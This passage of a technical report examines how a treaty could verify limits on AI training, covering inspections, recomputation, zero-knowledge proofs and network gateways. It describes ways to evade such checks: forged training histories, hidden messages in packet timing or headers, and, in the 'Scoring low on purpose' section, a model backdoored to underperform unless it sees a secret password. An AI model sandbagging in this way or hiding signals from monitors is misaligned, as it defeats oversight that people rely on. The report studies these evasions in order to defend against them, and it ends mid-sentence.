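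The factor of 625 overstates the danger at the bottom of the range, because 16 chips would take five years to exceed the limit in MIRI's ban. A hidden site with a thousand chips is more worrying, since it could exceed the limit in a month and satellites would probably miss it. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the same site would need about eight years. Satellites are therefore fairly useful for enforcing a high limit, provided that nobody conceals a large site or links many small ones, but of little use for enforcing a low one.

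This is also why the search for hidden chips fails before the other controls do. A registry tracks individual chips, and inspectors at a known site can cut the power as a last resort, so neither control depends much on the number of chips needed for a violation. That number matters more for satellites and power records, because they detect sites rather than chips. Stopping the flow of new chips would at least keep the hidden stock from growing.

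### Sending people inside

Some supporters of a slowdown think governments could verify one now with existing technology. Under their proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk through the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, using AI systems to help them search. Companies already keep most of these records for their own use. The inspectors could enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research by themselves. The supporters point out that American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases to count warheads.

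Inspection would probably work well at a declared site. A large project that runs for months is hard to keep out of messages, schedules and computing bills, and a company that kept false records would need many employees to go along with it.

Inspectors who read a company's code and experiment logs would also learn how to train its models, whereas counting warheads doesn't teach anyone how to build a better one. Supporters reply that rivals steal these secrets anyway, through hacking, bribery and staff who change jobs. This is partly true, but spies take risks to get fragments, and inspectors would be allowed to see nearly everything. Whichever country was ahead would give up more. Anthropic redacted even METR's report, so it is unlikely to welcome officials from a rival state.

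A government might also refuse to let the inspectors in. Supporters answer that a refusal would be a warning, as it is at a nuclear enrichment plant, and that other states could respond with sanctions or sabotage. This argument is strong for known civilian sites, but military and intelligence agencies will have data centres that they won't open to a rival under any agreement. If every refusal counts as a violation, both rivals could be in breach on the first day, and if these data centres are exempt, a government that wants to cheat will use one.

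The largest data centres are few enough to inspect. Stationing twenty inspectors at each of the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would take 6,700 to 26,500 people, a large force but one that two superpowers could easily provide. Cameras and seals could reduce the number of inspectors. Ansari thinks such equipment need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

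Smaller sites would overwhelm inspectors. Some 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, so if inspectors visited a thousand at random each year, any particular one would have a 3 to 10 per cent chance of a visit that year. The visits would have to be unannounced, because a van can carry away two servers in an afternoon. Undeclared sites would not be on the inspectors' list. To find them, the supporters rely on chip records and satellites, the methods that work worst for small sites.

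Inspectors could therefore make an early agreement possible if both governments were frightened enough to accept losing secrets and the limit was high enough that only big sites mattered. A government that refused to let its rival read its companies' code would have to offer other evidence of how its declared chips had been used.

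## Re-running a sample of declared work

A developer could give inspectors a record of every computation on its chips and let them choose a few to repeat. If the developer records that a certain model gave a certain answer to a prompt, the inspectors can run the model on that prompt again and compare the answers. Repeating everything would take as much computing as the original work, so this method, called recomputation, relies on random samples. The developer has to commit to the records before it learns which ones the inspectors will pick.

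### Shavit's scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, works out how a treaty could use recomputation to enforce a limit on large training runs. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. About once every ten days, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would copy those weights and store a hash of the copy, while the owner kept the copy itself. The copying would happen at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

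The developer would also keep a "training transcript" containing the training data in the order they were used, the settings of the run, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved during training. Developers already save checkpoints during large runs.

Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering, read the stored hashes and ask the developer for the transcript behind each one. To test a transcript, they would re-run a few segments of the training, starting each from a saved checkpoint and using the data listed next, to see whether they arrived at the following checkpoint. They would do this on a "trusted cluster" that both sides accept and that has no outside connection. A genuine transcript shows how much computation the run took and what data went into it, so the inspectors can check both against the rules.

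The number of chips to inspect depends heavily on the compute limit for training runs. Shavit assumed a world with ten million chips as fast as an H100 and wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching a run at twice the limit within a month of its end. Inspectors would need to check some 6,000 chips a year for a limit of about 10²⁶ FLOP, and 2.4 million for a limit the size of GPT-3's training run, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The same formula gives about 760,000 for MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit supposes, enforcing the 10²⁶ limit would take six inspectors and enforcing MIRI's would take 760.

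The scheme had gaps from the start. Many chips already in use lacked the security features it needed. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for the firmware to distinguish this from AI work, so some chips would have to be exempt. The biggest gap was that nobody knew how to make a transcript that a determined government could not forge.

### Forged transcripts

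*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method of re-running segments of training to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it. The owner saves checkpoints at regular intervals, records which data the model used between them, and hashes the data. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a training history that leads to them, and Jia and colleagues argued that this would take at least as much work as training the model. To save effort, the checker re-runs only the intervals where the weights changed most, since an invented history probably contains a large jump somewhere.

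Other researchers soon found ways to forge training histories that passed verification. A forger could choose a convenient starting point, tailor the data to push the weights in the desired direction, or join two separate runs and disguise the join. A government hiding a forbidden run is a more dangerous forger than a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. The government has already trained the model, knows its real history, and might be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the run.

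Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made forgery harder in two ways. The first concerns the random seed, the number from which a computer generates all the "random" choices in a run. The developer has to calculate the seed s from the training data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of data, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and r is a short number that the developer may choose. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Any change to the data changes the seed, so a forger who adjusts the data to suit the starting weights also changes those weights.

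A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than other text, and the advantage fades as training continues. Their second method uses this effect to check training transcripts. Inspectors take 1 per cent of the data and test whether each checkpoint best predicts the text that, according to the transcript, it trained on most recently. The new tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training run, so inspectors can apply them to every segment and re-run only the suspicious ones. In experiments with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the tests detected histories that joined two runs or contained invented checkpoints. Models with up to a billion weights also predicted recent training text better, and the effect was clearer in larger models.

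Re-running a segment can reveal extra data that the developer never declared, which these tests cannot do because the inspectors do not know what to look for. In one experiment, it exposed a segment to which the researchers had added just 5 per cent of undeclared data from a different source. But inspectors have to pick the right segment, and Choi and colleagues concede that inspectors would miss a modest addition to a few segments.

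The seed also has to exist before training starts, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data as it goes. This is a serious limitation because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues called their tests an opening proposal and did not claim to have proved them secure. Three years later, Ansari still rated cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the mechanisms a treaty would need.

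### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction p of the records is false. A random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false and inspectors check 3,200 at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent. The total number of records hardly affects this chance as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 3,200 checks work about as well for a trillion records as for a million.

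The number of checks inspectors need depends on how large a share of the records a violation would take up. A country with a million H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year at realistic speeds. If it disguised an illegal run of 10²⁶ FLOP as something else, the false records would cover about 0.8 per cent of its computing. Inspectors who sampled in proportion to computation would need about 380 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. For an illegal run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need about 38,000.

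The formula also holds only if checking a false record always exposes it. If checking exposes it only half the time, the chance of detection in the first example falls from 96 to 80 per cent.

A sample can include only work that the developer declared and logged, so it would miss a secret overnight training run that nobody logged. Baker and colleagues want a verifier to find out four things, and recomputation directly checks only one of them, whether the declarations are accurate. An accurate declaration makes it much easier to decide whether the declared work was permitted.

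Recomputation can also indirectly help inspectors rule out undeclared work at a known site. Under what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", inspectors add up the chip-hours they have verified and work out whether the rest would be enough for a violation. As with the count of a country's chips, even a small unexplained share can be enough. Inspectors therefore benefit from records that the developer did not write, such as the hashes in Shavit's scheme or the captured network traffic that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to use. Recomputation does not help inspectors find chips at undeclared sites.

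### Why honest re-runs differ

Two honest runs of the same computation often give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the sums. For example, in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI chips often use, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 gives 1 when worked from left to right. But if a chip computes −65,504 + 1 first, it gets −65,503, which the 16-bit format cannot represent. The chip rounds this back to −65,504, and the total is 0. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal for signed training records, treated training as fully repeatable, with no such differences between runs.

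AI chips add up thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the same batch. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a sum of four products that comes to 0 on one Nvidia chip, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100. A difference that small can make a language model choose a different word, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. In one test, 1,000 runs of the same prompt through the same model produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always pick the most likely word. During training, the differences build up with each step.

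Inspectors therefore usually accept a result that is close enough. They set the threshold by repeating honest work on several kinds of chips, measuring how much the results vary, and choosing a limit that nearly all of them pass. If one honest record in a hundred still fails, a sample of 3,200 produces about 32 false alarms, which two suspicious governments would have to investigate. A looser threshold avoids these false alarms but makes cheating easier to hide. A developer might run a version of the declared model that needs less compute and use the spare capacity for something else, slip undeclared requests into a batch, or hide a message in the small variations that the threshold allows.

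Checking more records does not help if the false ones fall within the tolerance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) applies this point to multi-step AI workflows. Badash and colleagues add that a tolerance that works well for ordinary errors is not guaranteed to work against someone deliberately exploiting it.

### Replaying a model's answers

The best measurements so far concern inference. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, reduced the room for cheating by making the developer record the random seed behind each answer. A language model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. A common way to choose among them is to add random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a "temperature" T that sets how adventurous the model is, and take the token with the highest total. An inspector who has the seed can reproduce the noise and calculate how far the recorded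 token c falls short of the best one:

δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + Tgᵢ) − (ℓ_c + Tg_c).

If the two sides pick the same token, δ is zero. In the experiments this happened for more than 98 per cent of tokens, and the average δ over many tokens showed whether something was wrong.

The researchers tested three models with between 8 and 30 billion weights. One form of cheating was to store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but makes the model slightly worse. The method distinguished this from honest work almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs. Subtler changes took several thousand tokens to detect. With one model, inspectors who had to allow for different types of chips could not detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a rare fault in how the model picked tokens, without too many false alarms. They could detect both when the two sides used the same equipment.

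In a second version, the developer saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. This detected the 4-bit weights after only two tokens. But the fingerprint shows only that the declared model processed the text. The developer could have produced the text some other way and run it through the model afterwards, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions for critical applications. Both require the inspector to have the model's weights, which is a serious problem if the model is secret.

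### Exact repetition

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that inspectors may not need a tolerance when they re-run inference. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, found that repeated runs matched to the last bit if they used the same chip type, weights, software, batch size and division of the model among chips. Two chips of the same type in different data centres gave identical results. The only truly random behaviour came from routines, used for some compressed models, that add parallel results in whatever order they arrive. Most of the conditions for a match stay fixed for long periods, so the developer would need to log little more than the batch size at each step.

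Inspectors would not need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four Nvidia chips round numbers. In a test on one part of a small language model, all 71 million intermediate values matched the real chip's. Badash and colleagues had already reproduced the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia chips in the same way.

When a re-run repeats the computation exactly, the record should match it to the last digit, so differences in rounding can reveal undeclared work. A developer that added an undeclared request to a batch would often change the last digits of the other answers. This doesn't always work, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and with prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens the batch size stopped affecting how the model processed the prompt.

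Cankaya tested the full imitation on a model with only 4 billion weights. Most frontier models have a more complicated design, using only some of their weights for each token. Several models of that kind also gave exactly the same results when re-run on real chips, and Cankaya expects the program to extend to them. An agreement with China would require similar work on Chinese chips.

Exact repetition of training is further off, because more of its routines add results in whatever order they arrive. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved it across three types of Nvidia chip by calculating more precisely than necessary, rounding the results, and having the trainer share its rounding decisions with the auditor. Their largest model had 117 million weights, and Badash and colleagues point out that the rounding decisions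 take a lot of space to store. It may be easier to require repeatable routines from the start. Cankaya reports that frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable.

### What it costs and where it happens

Checking inference takes little compute. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, replaying 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can do in less than three hours. The inspector already has the answers and can feed each one through the model in a single pass, which is several times faster than generating it word by word. Imitating the chips in software is much slower, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough.

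Training takes far more computation to check because the segments are so large. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints during a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each segment between checkpoints takes 10²³ FLOP, which would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s for about three days. If a tenth of the segments were false, inspectors would need to re-run about 30 for a 95 per cent chance of catching one, which would take three months. If one in a hundred were false, they would need to re-run about 260, which would take two years. Choi and colleagues suggest having the developer repeat a chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints more often, so that inspectors can re-run a smaller piece.

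The trusted cluster is also meant to protect the developer's secrets. Under Shavit's plan, the developer first gives the inspectors only hashes of its transcripts. It later brings the data and weights to the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports whether the checks passed. The cluster can also test the finished model or search the data for prohibited material without showing either to the inspectors.

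Both governments would have to trust this facility completely. The government under inspection would worry about leaks, and its rival would worry about chips rigged to approve everything. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing of this kind "a tall order". The facility would also attract spies, since over time many of the world's most valuable models would pass through it. If Cankaya's method works for large models, the part of the facility that checks inference could use ordinary processors, which might be easier to agree on than advanced AI chips.

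Another option is to leave the weights where they are. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for companies that pay a cloud provider to adapt its model to their data. The provider divides the training into small blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps, and commits to the values at the edges of every block. The customer picks some blocks, and a secure enclave, a protected area inside one of the provider's own processors, re-runs them and reports only the results. The paper does not consider attacks on the enclave. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer, but a government would have the enclave in its own building and could spend years trying to break into it. Cryptographic proofs would in principle let a rival check the work without an enclave or a shared facility.

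## Zero-knowledge proofs about models and training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show a rival that a computation followed the rules without handing over the model, sharing a building or relying on a secure chip. A simple version needs no mathematics. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Bob puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, Alice can always answer correctly. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Bob is convinced that the colours differ, but he hasn't learned what colour either ball is.

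Cryptographers want such proofs to have four properties, which *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines for claims about language models. Completeness means an honest prover with a true claim can convince the verifier. Soundness means a prover with a false claim has only a negligible chance of doing so. Proofs about AI models usually guarantee this only against provers who cannot solve certain very hard mathematical problems. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. One test is whether the verifier could have faked a record of the whole exchange alone. Bob could, because he always knows whether he swapped the balls. Succinctness means the proof is short and takes much less time to check than the original computation takes to run.

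### Turning a model into equations

The proofs use whole numbers that wrap round to zero at a large prime p, as hours do on a clock. In Liang and colleagues' system, p has 77 digits. To convert the model's weights to whole numbers, the developer multiplies each one by a fixed scale and rounds the result.

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, where every entry in the result is a sum:

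C(i, j) = Σₖ A(i, k) B(k, j).

To check long sums cheaply, the prover turns each table of numbers into a polynomial that matches the table when its variables are 0 or 1. For example, a table with the entries 3, 1, 4 and 2 becomes g(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y, because g(0, 0) = 3, g(0, 1) = 1, g(1, 0) = 4 and g(1, 1) = 2. The prover commits to the table and claims that its entries add up to 10. A method called sumcheck tests the claim in two rounds:

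1. The prover adds up the two values of y and sends g₁(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 4 + 6 = 10 and picks a random x, say 5. Since g₁(5) = 14, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 14.
2. The prover sends g₂(y) = g(5, y) = 8 − 2y. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 8 + 6 = 14 and picks a random y, say 7. The prover now has to show only that g(5, 7) = −6.

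The prover settles this last claim by opening the commitment at that one point, without revealing the rest of the table.

If the prover had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a false line in the first round to make the sum equal 11. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly has the wrong value at a random x, and the prover must then defend another false claim. A table with 2ⁿ entries takes n rounds, and a cheating prover escapes detection with probability at most dn/p, where d is the highest power of any variable. In Liang and colleagues' longest check, on about eight million entries, n is 23 and d is 4, so the probability is less than one in 10⁷⁴.

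To check a whole network, the verifier starts from a claim about the network's output. A sumcheck on the last layer reduces this to one claim about that layer's weights and another about its input, which is the output of the layer before. The prover repeats this back through the network until the only claims left are about the committed tables and the original input. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkLoRA* that plain sumcheck reveals a few values calculated from the secret tables, so the prover has to mask them with random numbers. The prover can also derive the verifier's random picks from a hash of the exchange so far, which makes the proof a file that any government can check for itself.

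### Lookups, rounding and cost

Networks also use functions that are not sums or products, such as exponentials, and these would take too many polynomial equations. Instead, both sides agree on a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. It packs each pair into one number and proves that

Σᵢ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

for a random β. Here sᵢ are the pairs used, tⱼ are the entries in the table, and mⱼ is the number of times the prover used each entry. A pair that is missing from the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match.

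There are a great many lookups because a language model compares each token with the others in the text, then uses a function called softmax to turn the results into proportions. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples this work. In Liang and colleagues' tests, softmax took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time.

Another difficulty is that AI chips round their results as they go, while the proof uses exact arithmetic. The proof therefore describes a whole-number copy of the model, not quite what the chips did. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof system that accepts any answer within a small margin of the exact result and almost always rejects one outside a wider margin. The hard part was stopping a cheat from exploiting a little of the permitted error at every step. The result is still theoretical, so for now a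 developer who wants the proof to match its records exactly has to run the model in whole numbers too.

AI hardware is also poorly suited to producing these proofs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that many proof systems multiply 256-bit numbers, while AI chips get their speed from multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit ones. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of fine-tuning (further training) on a model with 7 billion weights, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes, so the job fits on one chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

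### Proving where an answer came from

A developer can use these methods to prove three quite different statements:

- this model gave this output;
- this model came from this training procedure and these data;
- this model, which the developer committed to beforehand, scores this well on the auditor's questions.

A proof that a model gave a certain output could help enforce a rule that companies may deploy only approved models. The developer would commit to the approved weights and then prove that its answers came from them. This keeps the weights secret, unlike replay methods that require the inspector to have the model.

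Xia and colleagues report that the zkLLM system takes 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens. Running the model on the same text takes less than a second. Proving every answer is therefore impractical, but a developer could commit to a log of its answers and prove a random sample. If inspectors chose 3,200 entries of 2,048 tokens each, a hundred A100s could prove them all in about seven hours, though proofs for a frontier model would take much longer.

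The start-up Attestable reports a far higher speed, 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 31 billion weights. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that, as of 12 August 2026, the company had not said which proof system it used. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether someone could forge the proofs.

### Proving how a model was trained

Enforcing a cap on training requires proof of how the developer trained the model, which takes far more computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built a system called Kaizen that proves each step of training and combines the proofs into one. The final proof is under two megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the training. They tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, using 16 images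 per step. The first version took 22 minutes to prove a step, and Liang and colleagues give a later figure of about 15 minutes.

At 15 minutes a step, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. Several machines could prove different steps at once, but the total work would be the same. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that any method that proves all of training this way needs work proportional to the number of steps. A model with a trillion weights is also 100,000 times the size of VGG-11.

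Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove if the developer freezes the original model and trains only a small add-on (LoRA). Liao and colleagues' system takes about two to four minutes to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on texts of 2,048 tokens, depending on the size of the add-on. Xia and colleagues list two to four 80-gigabyte chips for these tests but no model size, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement this is. At 16.8 seconds per step, a thousand steps would take under five hours.

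Akgül and colleagues' proof also covers the data. The developer commits to a list of sources and quotas, and the proof shows that training kept to them. A treaty could use such quotas to exclude certain biological data, for example, but a developer could still falsely label a prohibited file before committing to it. The proof also doesn't cover the original model's training, which may have used most of the computation.

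Zero-knowledge proofs of training can hide the weights and the data, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they do not hide the training procedure, because the verifier needs it to check the proof. That procedure might be worth as much to a rival as the weights.

### Proving a sample of training steps

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) aims to make proofs practical for a treaty by combining them with random sampling. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, it would also commit to some of the intermediate values in every layer, and devices on the network cables would record traffic between the machines. The auditor would then pick steps for the developer to prove. The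 developer would hide its methods by using a general checking program that takes the private description as a secret input.

This proof would follow the chips' actual arithmetic, including the rounding. That rules out the usual shortcuts for checking a matrix multiplication, because they add the numbers in a different order and so round differently. The auditor would instead pick 4,605 entries at random from each large matrix multiplication and have the developer prove that each is correct. The chance of missing every wrong entry would be about 10⁻²⁰ if 1 per cent of the entries were wrong, and about 1 per cent if only 0.1 per cent were wrong.

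The developer could also prove that it stayed below a compute cap. Each step proof would carry a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t) ≤ F_max,

where f(t) is the computation in step t according to the committed description. If the total passed the cap, the developer could not produce a valid proof.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full training step of a model with 405 billion weights would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000. Proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, for a model that cost about $100 million to train. They therefore propose proving only ten full steps and thousands of smaller pieces, for about $326,000. Training itself would cost 2 to 10 per cent more, mainly because the chips would have to give exactly repeatable results. By contrast, they cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply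 the cost of training by about 500,000.

These figures are mostly projections. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is about three years away and list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving, in the arithmetic the chips actually use, the backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight during training. They say nobody has done this for a complete language model, and set a first target of only a million weights. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier development now involves at least one of these, so the first working version might cover few of the training runs relevant to a treaty.

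### Proving a score

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving training by proving only what the finished model can do. Their protocol, zkLLMPoT, makes the developer commit to the model before it sees the test:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The developer turns the measurement and the model's architecture into a fixed set of equations.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
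3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them, reports the score, and commits to the intermediate values in every layer.
5. The developer proves, layer by layer, that the committed weights give that score. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is in the acceptable range.

The developer cannot train the model on the test texts, because changing the weights would break the commitment. The default score is the model's loss on text that the auditor picks:

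L = −Σ log P(next token | text so far).

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting this quantity. With a commitment, a rival would at least know that the company had not swapped in another model for the measurement, though the company could still have a better model that it never submitted.

Proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on one A100 with a 512-token text. For the four smaller models, committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, once per model. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Liang and colleagues got these totals by timing the main operations separately, on artificial data of the right dimensions, and adding the times. They did not time a complete proof of a real model's score. At the 13-billion-weight model's speed, a test with a thousand texts would take about a day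 and a half on one chip. Tests in which a model reasons for tens of thousands of tokens would take far longer, because of softmax.

The protocol takes little computation because it doesn't check how the developer trained the model, and it takes the same amount whether training ran for a thousand steps or a million. The proof therefore shows nothing about the training data or the amount of compute used, so a developer that trained its model with ten times the permitted compute could still pass. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret, and needs new texts for each new model because the developer sees the old ones.

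Some tests do not fit this format. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may depend on an expert's judgement or a laboratory experiment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, show that no zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that relies on outside answers of this kind. Proofs become possible if the outside source signs each answer, but both governments would then have to trust the signer.

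### Scoring low on purpose

Liang and colleagues designed their protocol for a developer who wants a high score, but under a treaty that limits capability, a developer would want a low one. The proof shows that the committed weights produced the score, but it doesn't show that the score reflects the model's full ability. A developer could train a model to fail at virology unless the prompt contains a secret password, and the proof of its low score would still be valid. Choosing the questions after the developer commits to the weights would not help much, since the model would only need to recognise the subject to fail.

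A developer could also commit to a deliberately damaged copy of its model and keep the good one. To prevent this, a treaty could require developers to prove that a sample of their answers to customers came from the tested model. A developer that had damaged its model would then have to give customers the damaged version. This requirement would not catch the password trick, or a better model that the developer used only for its own research.

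Auditors without access to a model's weights could still use further training to look for hidden abilities. They could ask the developer to train the model, then prove both that the training followed their instructions and what the model scored afterward. With Liao and colleagues' system, proving a thousand training steps on a model with 13 billion weights would take about three days. Such proofs cover the training of small add-ons to the model, which might not bring out every hidden ability, but this test would be much harder to cheat.

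A stronger remedy would be to prove something about every possible input. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) do a limited version of this by proving that no sufficiently small change to a given input alters a model's classification. The proof takes five minutes for a network with 2.9 million weights. To rule out a secret password, a proof would have to cover all inputs, not just those close to a known one, in a model that might be several hundred thousand times larger.

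### Runs that nobody proves

The main limit of these proofs for arms control is that a proof about one training run reveals nothing about any other. A developer could prove that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP followed every rule while training a much larger model in another building. Like recomputation, proofs cover only declared work, so the regime would still need to account for all the chips.

A valid proof does not show which chips did the work. Suppose a developer trains a permitted model at a secret site, then tells inspectors that the run occupied 10,000 declared chips for three months. The proof would be valid, but the declared chips could have spent those three months on forbidden work. Inspectors would need independent evidence of where the run took place, which is one reason Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to record network traffic.

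Proving everything the known chips do would take too much computing. If proofs took a thousand times as much computing as the work itself, a country with a million chips could use only about a thousand of them for anything else. Inspectors would also have to make sure the other 999,000 were really generating proofs.

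## Watching a data centre from outside its chips

Re-runs and proofs do not show whether a known site is also doing undeclared work. To check, inspectors need evidence other than the operator's own records. They could copy the data entering and leaving the site, or measure the electricity its chips use.

Rivals have two reasons to prefer outside monitoring to features inside the chips. They can add outside equipment to existing sites, whereas Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing just four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also avoid relying on a chip that one side designed, since Beijing would have little reason to trust data from an American chip about an American data centre.

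Outside devices could also spy on a site or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design, scan every device and take a random sample apart. The main drawback is imprecision, because inspectors have to infer what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues therefore think outside monitoring best suits the early stages of an agreement, when a small undeclared share of computing would not matter much. Precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

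### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would make it very hard for an operator to get the results of undeclared work out of a data centre. All traffic between the chips and the outside world would have to pass through it. Data usually arrive encrypted, and equipment at the edge of the site decrypts them. The gateway sits just behind that equipment, where network taps copy the traffic in both directions. An answer on its way to a customer goes through five steps:

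1. The gateway cleans the header of each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. Some header values are arbitrary, so an operator could use them to carry a message. The gateway overwrites them with fixed values or with random numbers that both sides generated, and keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right place.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message.
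3. The verifier's processor hashes the contents of the packets in groups.
4. The hashes travel to the verifier along a separate optical fibre. The verifier records when each one arrived and never receives the data.
5. The operator stores the data. If the verifier later challenges a hash, the operator takes the data behind it to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks that the hash matches.

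To generate a random number, each side's device picks a string of bits and commits to it. Both then reveal their strings, a and b, and the gateway uses

r = a ⊕ b,

which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can change its string after seeing the other's, so r is random as long as one side chose at random. Both sides can watch the gateway's output to confirm that it used r.

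The operator also needs to know that the verifier's processor, which handles private data, sends out only hashes. An optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of the signal, and the operator independently hashes the same data and compares every bit. The timing or shape of the light pulses could still carry hidden information, so the operator's device receives the signal and retransmits it as new pulses. A second splitter lets the verifier check that this device did not alter the hashes.

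This is why Cankaya and colleagues say that the design needs no processor that both sides trust. Each side relies on its own processors, and the other side can check what they send out. Both sides share the splitters, but these contain no electronics and either side can take one apart. Avoiding a shared processor is an advantage because there is no accepted way to prove that one is free of hidden flaws. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on LessWrong, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

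If a hash covered a single token, the verifier could easily guess that token, because a typical model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

The storage would be affordable. Even in a deliberately wasteful case, a site with 100,000 chips would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. The disks would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

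### What both sides must still trust

The gateway removes the need for a shared processor, but both governments would still depend on:

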